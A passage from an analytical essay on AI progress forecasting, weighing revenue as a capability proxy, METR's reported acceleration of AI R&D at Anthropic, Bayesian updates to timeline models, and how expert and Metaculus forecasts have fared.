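| February to May | 3.4 times | 7.9 points | 3.8 points |
| May to end of July | 1.4 times | 2.1 points | About 3 points |
| Whole period | 4.6 times | 10.0 points | About 7 points |

The best public score on the index rose by 6.6 points between December and April, and by only 0.8 more by June. Revenue therefore gives a reasonable estimate over half a year but a poor one over three months. Someone who relied on revenue would have thought in May that AI progress had doubled in pace, and in July that it was slowing down.

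Revenue depends on many things besides capability. A company can increase it by raising prices or advertising more. If the company has too few chips to serve everyone who wants its model, its revenue will jump when a new data centre opens, even if the model stays the same. Businesses may also take months to adopt a model, so sales in May can reflect what a model could do the previous autumn. And a company can take customers from a rival without any improvement in the best model available.

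One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog trusted revenue least of the three signs, because much of it came from trial projects at large companies and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. Another pointed out that competition can hold revenue down no matter how capable the models become.

The relationship between revenue and the ECI could also be partly a coincidence of timing. Revenue had been growing about tenfold a year while the index rose by 15 points a year, and almost any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will be correlated. A better test is whether revenue grows unusually fast when the index does, and a few months of data from one company can't establish that.

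The forecasters use the relationship to predict how capable AI will be at a given level of revenue, so they have to guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* suggests that one possible sign of this point would be AI coding revenue being about to exceed the combined income of all software engineers. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a guess that is three times too high will make the predicted date about seven months too late.

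They also expect revenue growth to slow soon, and use a median of five- to sevenfold a year. If the index keeps rising by 15 points a year, a tenfold increase in revenue would correspond to a rise of 18 to 21 points instead of 15. Their forecast therefore assumes that the past relationship between the index and revenue will change.

### What METR's report changed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that the pace of progress had doubled and credited AI with 80% of the extra pace. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the doubled pace, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI's contribution alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly what METR's 80% share implies (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had given such a large effect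 a probability of under 4%.

All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030. In August, the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. METR's finding, if correct, put AI's effect on research five months ahead of that scenario.

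To update their model, Lifland and colleagues ran it many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast by November. The median date in those runs was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May made the dates later. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Keeping the runs that match an observation is a reasonable way to apply Bayes' rule if the model is sound. But the model had treated the matching runs as very unlikely, and such a large surprise is also evidence that something is wrong with the model. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

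The measurement may also be wrong. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the data, and was 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. With 1.4, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at about 1.3 times, a much less surprising result.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% probability to an effect as large as 1.7 times, and METR would report such an effect 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, the forecaster should raise that probability to 25%. If METR would report an effect that wasn't real only 1% of the time, the probability should rise to 77%. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for readers to judge which error rate is closer to the truth. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community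 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic thought the report was missing too much, and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the forecasters revised their estimates in the right direction but should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying that their research was speeding up.

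### How other forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 33% on an earlier set of problems. The two sets may not be equally hard, but the forecast was probably much too low.

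The median expert also expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. For the forecast to be right, the horizon would have to grow by only 10% in almost eight months, when it had been doubling about every four months. METR's November results, in which recent models finished tasks that take a person about a week, make that very unlikely.

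Todd made the opposite mistake about the same model in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He used Anthropic's capability index to predict an 80% horizon of about 6 hours, almost twice what METR measured. To his credit, he had said in advance that METR's result would be one to watch.

FRI says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert still expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. FRI's demanding definition requires the AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so experts could be wrong about next year's test scores and still be right that such an AI is decades away.

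In July 2026, the median date for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, was August 2028. That was later than the median in 2025, even though benchmark scores had been rising quickly. But the question requires a single system to pass four tests, including a kind of Turing test and an old Atari game, and AI companies have little reason to arrange them. The date can also move later just because time passes, since someone who thinks the event has the same chance every month will always put the median the same distance away.

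### Which errors better observation would reduce

A forecaster can misjudge what AI can do now, how fast it is improving, or how a capability turns into an outcome such as a sale or a replaced worker.

Better observation helps most with estimating present capability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises the writer's estimate of time horizons on easily checked software tasks from about 4 times to about 20 times those on METR's tasks. It puts horizons on randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies at a half to a third of METR's. A model's horizon could therefore vary by a factor of 40 to 60 depending on the kind of task.

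The post found little sign that the gap between METR's tasks and companies' real work was growing quickly. Naam believes the gap between forecasts and real work widens every month, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. AI companies could help settle this by regularly publishing results on a random sample of their own tasks. Naam notes that Anthropic has released less detailed data of this kind than OpenAI.

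Errors in an assumed growth rate compound quickly. Over seven months, a time horizon that doubles every month grows by a factor of 128, while one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of only 3.4. *Over eight months of progress in two* considers a case where Mythos Preview has a horizon of 87 hours that doubles every month. After seven months, the horizon would be 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. With those monthly doublings, the AI Futures Project's model predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher in January 2027. The essay warns that the rate might change, and METR's results in November were far below five years.

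More frequent measurements would have exposed that error within a few months. But they can't show whether a trend will continue, and even people with inside access may not be able to tell what is causing it. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Testing models more closely helps least in reducing errors about outcomes. Someone could know exactly what Claude can do and still be badly wrong about Anthropic's revenue next year, because they would also need data on prices, computing capacity and how long customers take to adopt a new model. Nobody can yet observe how much faster programmers must become before a company would give up its human engineers, but in Kokotajlo's simple model this matters less than the other assumptions. Raising the required speedup from 20 to 32 times delays his forecast date by less than four months.
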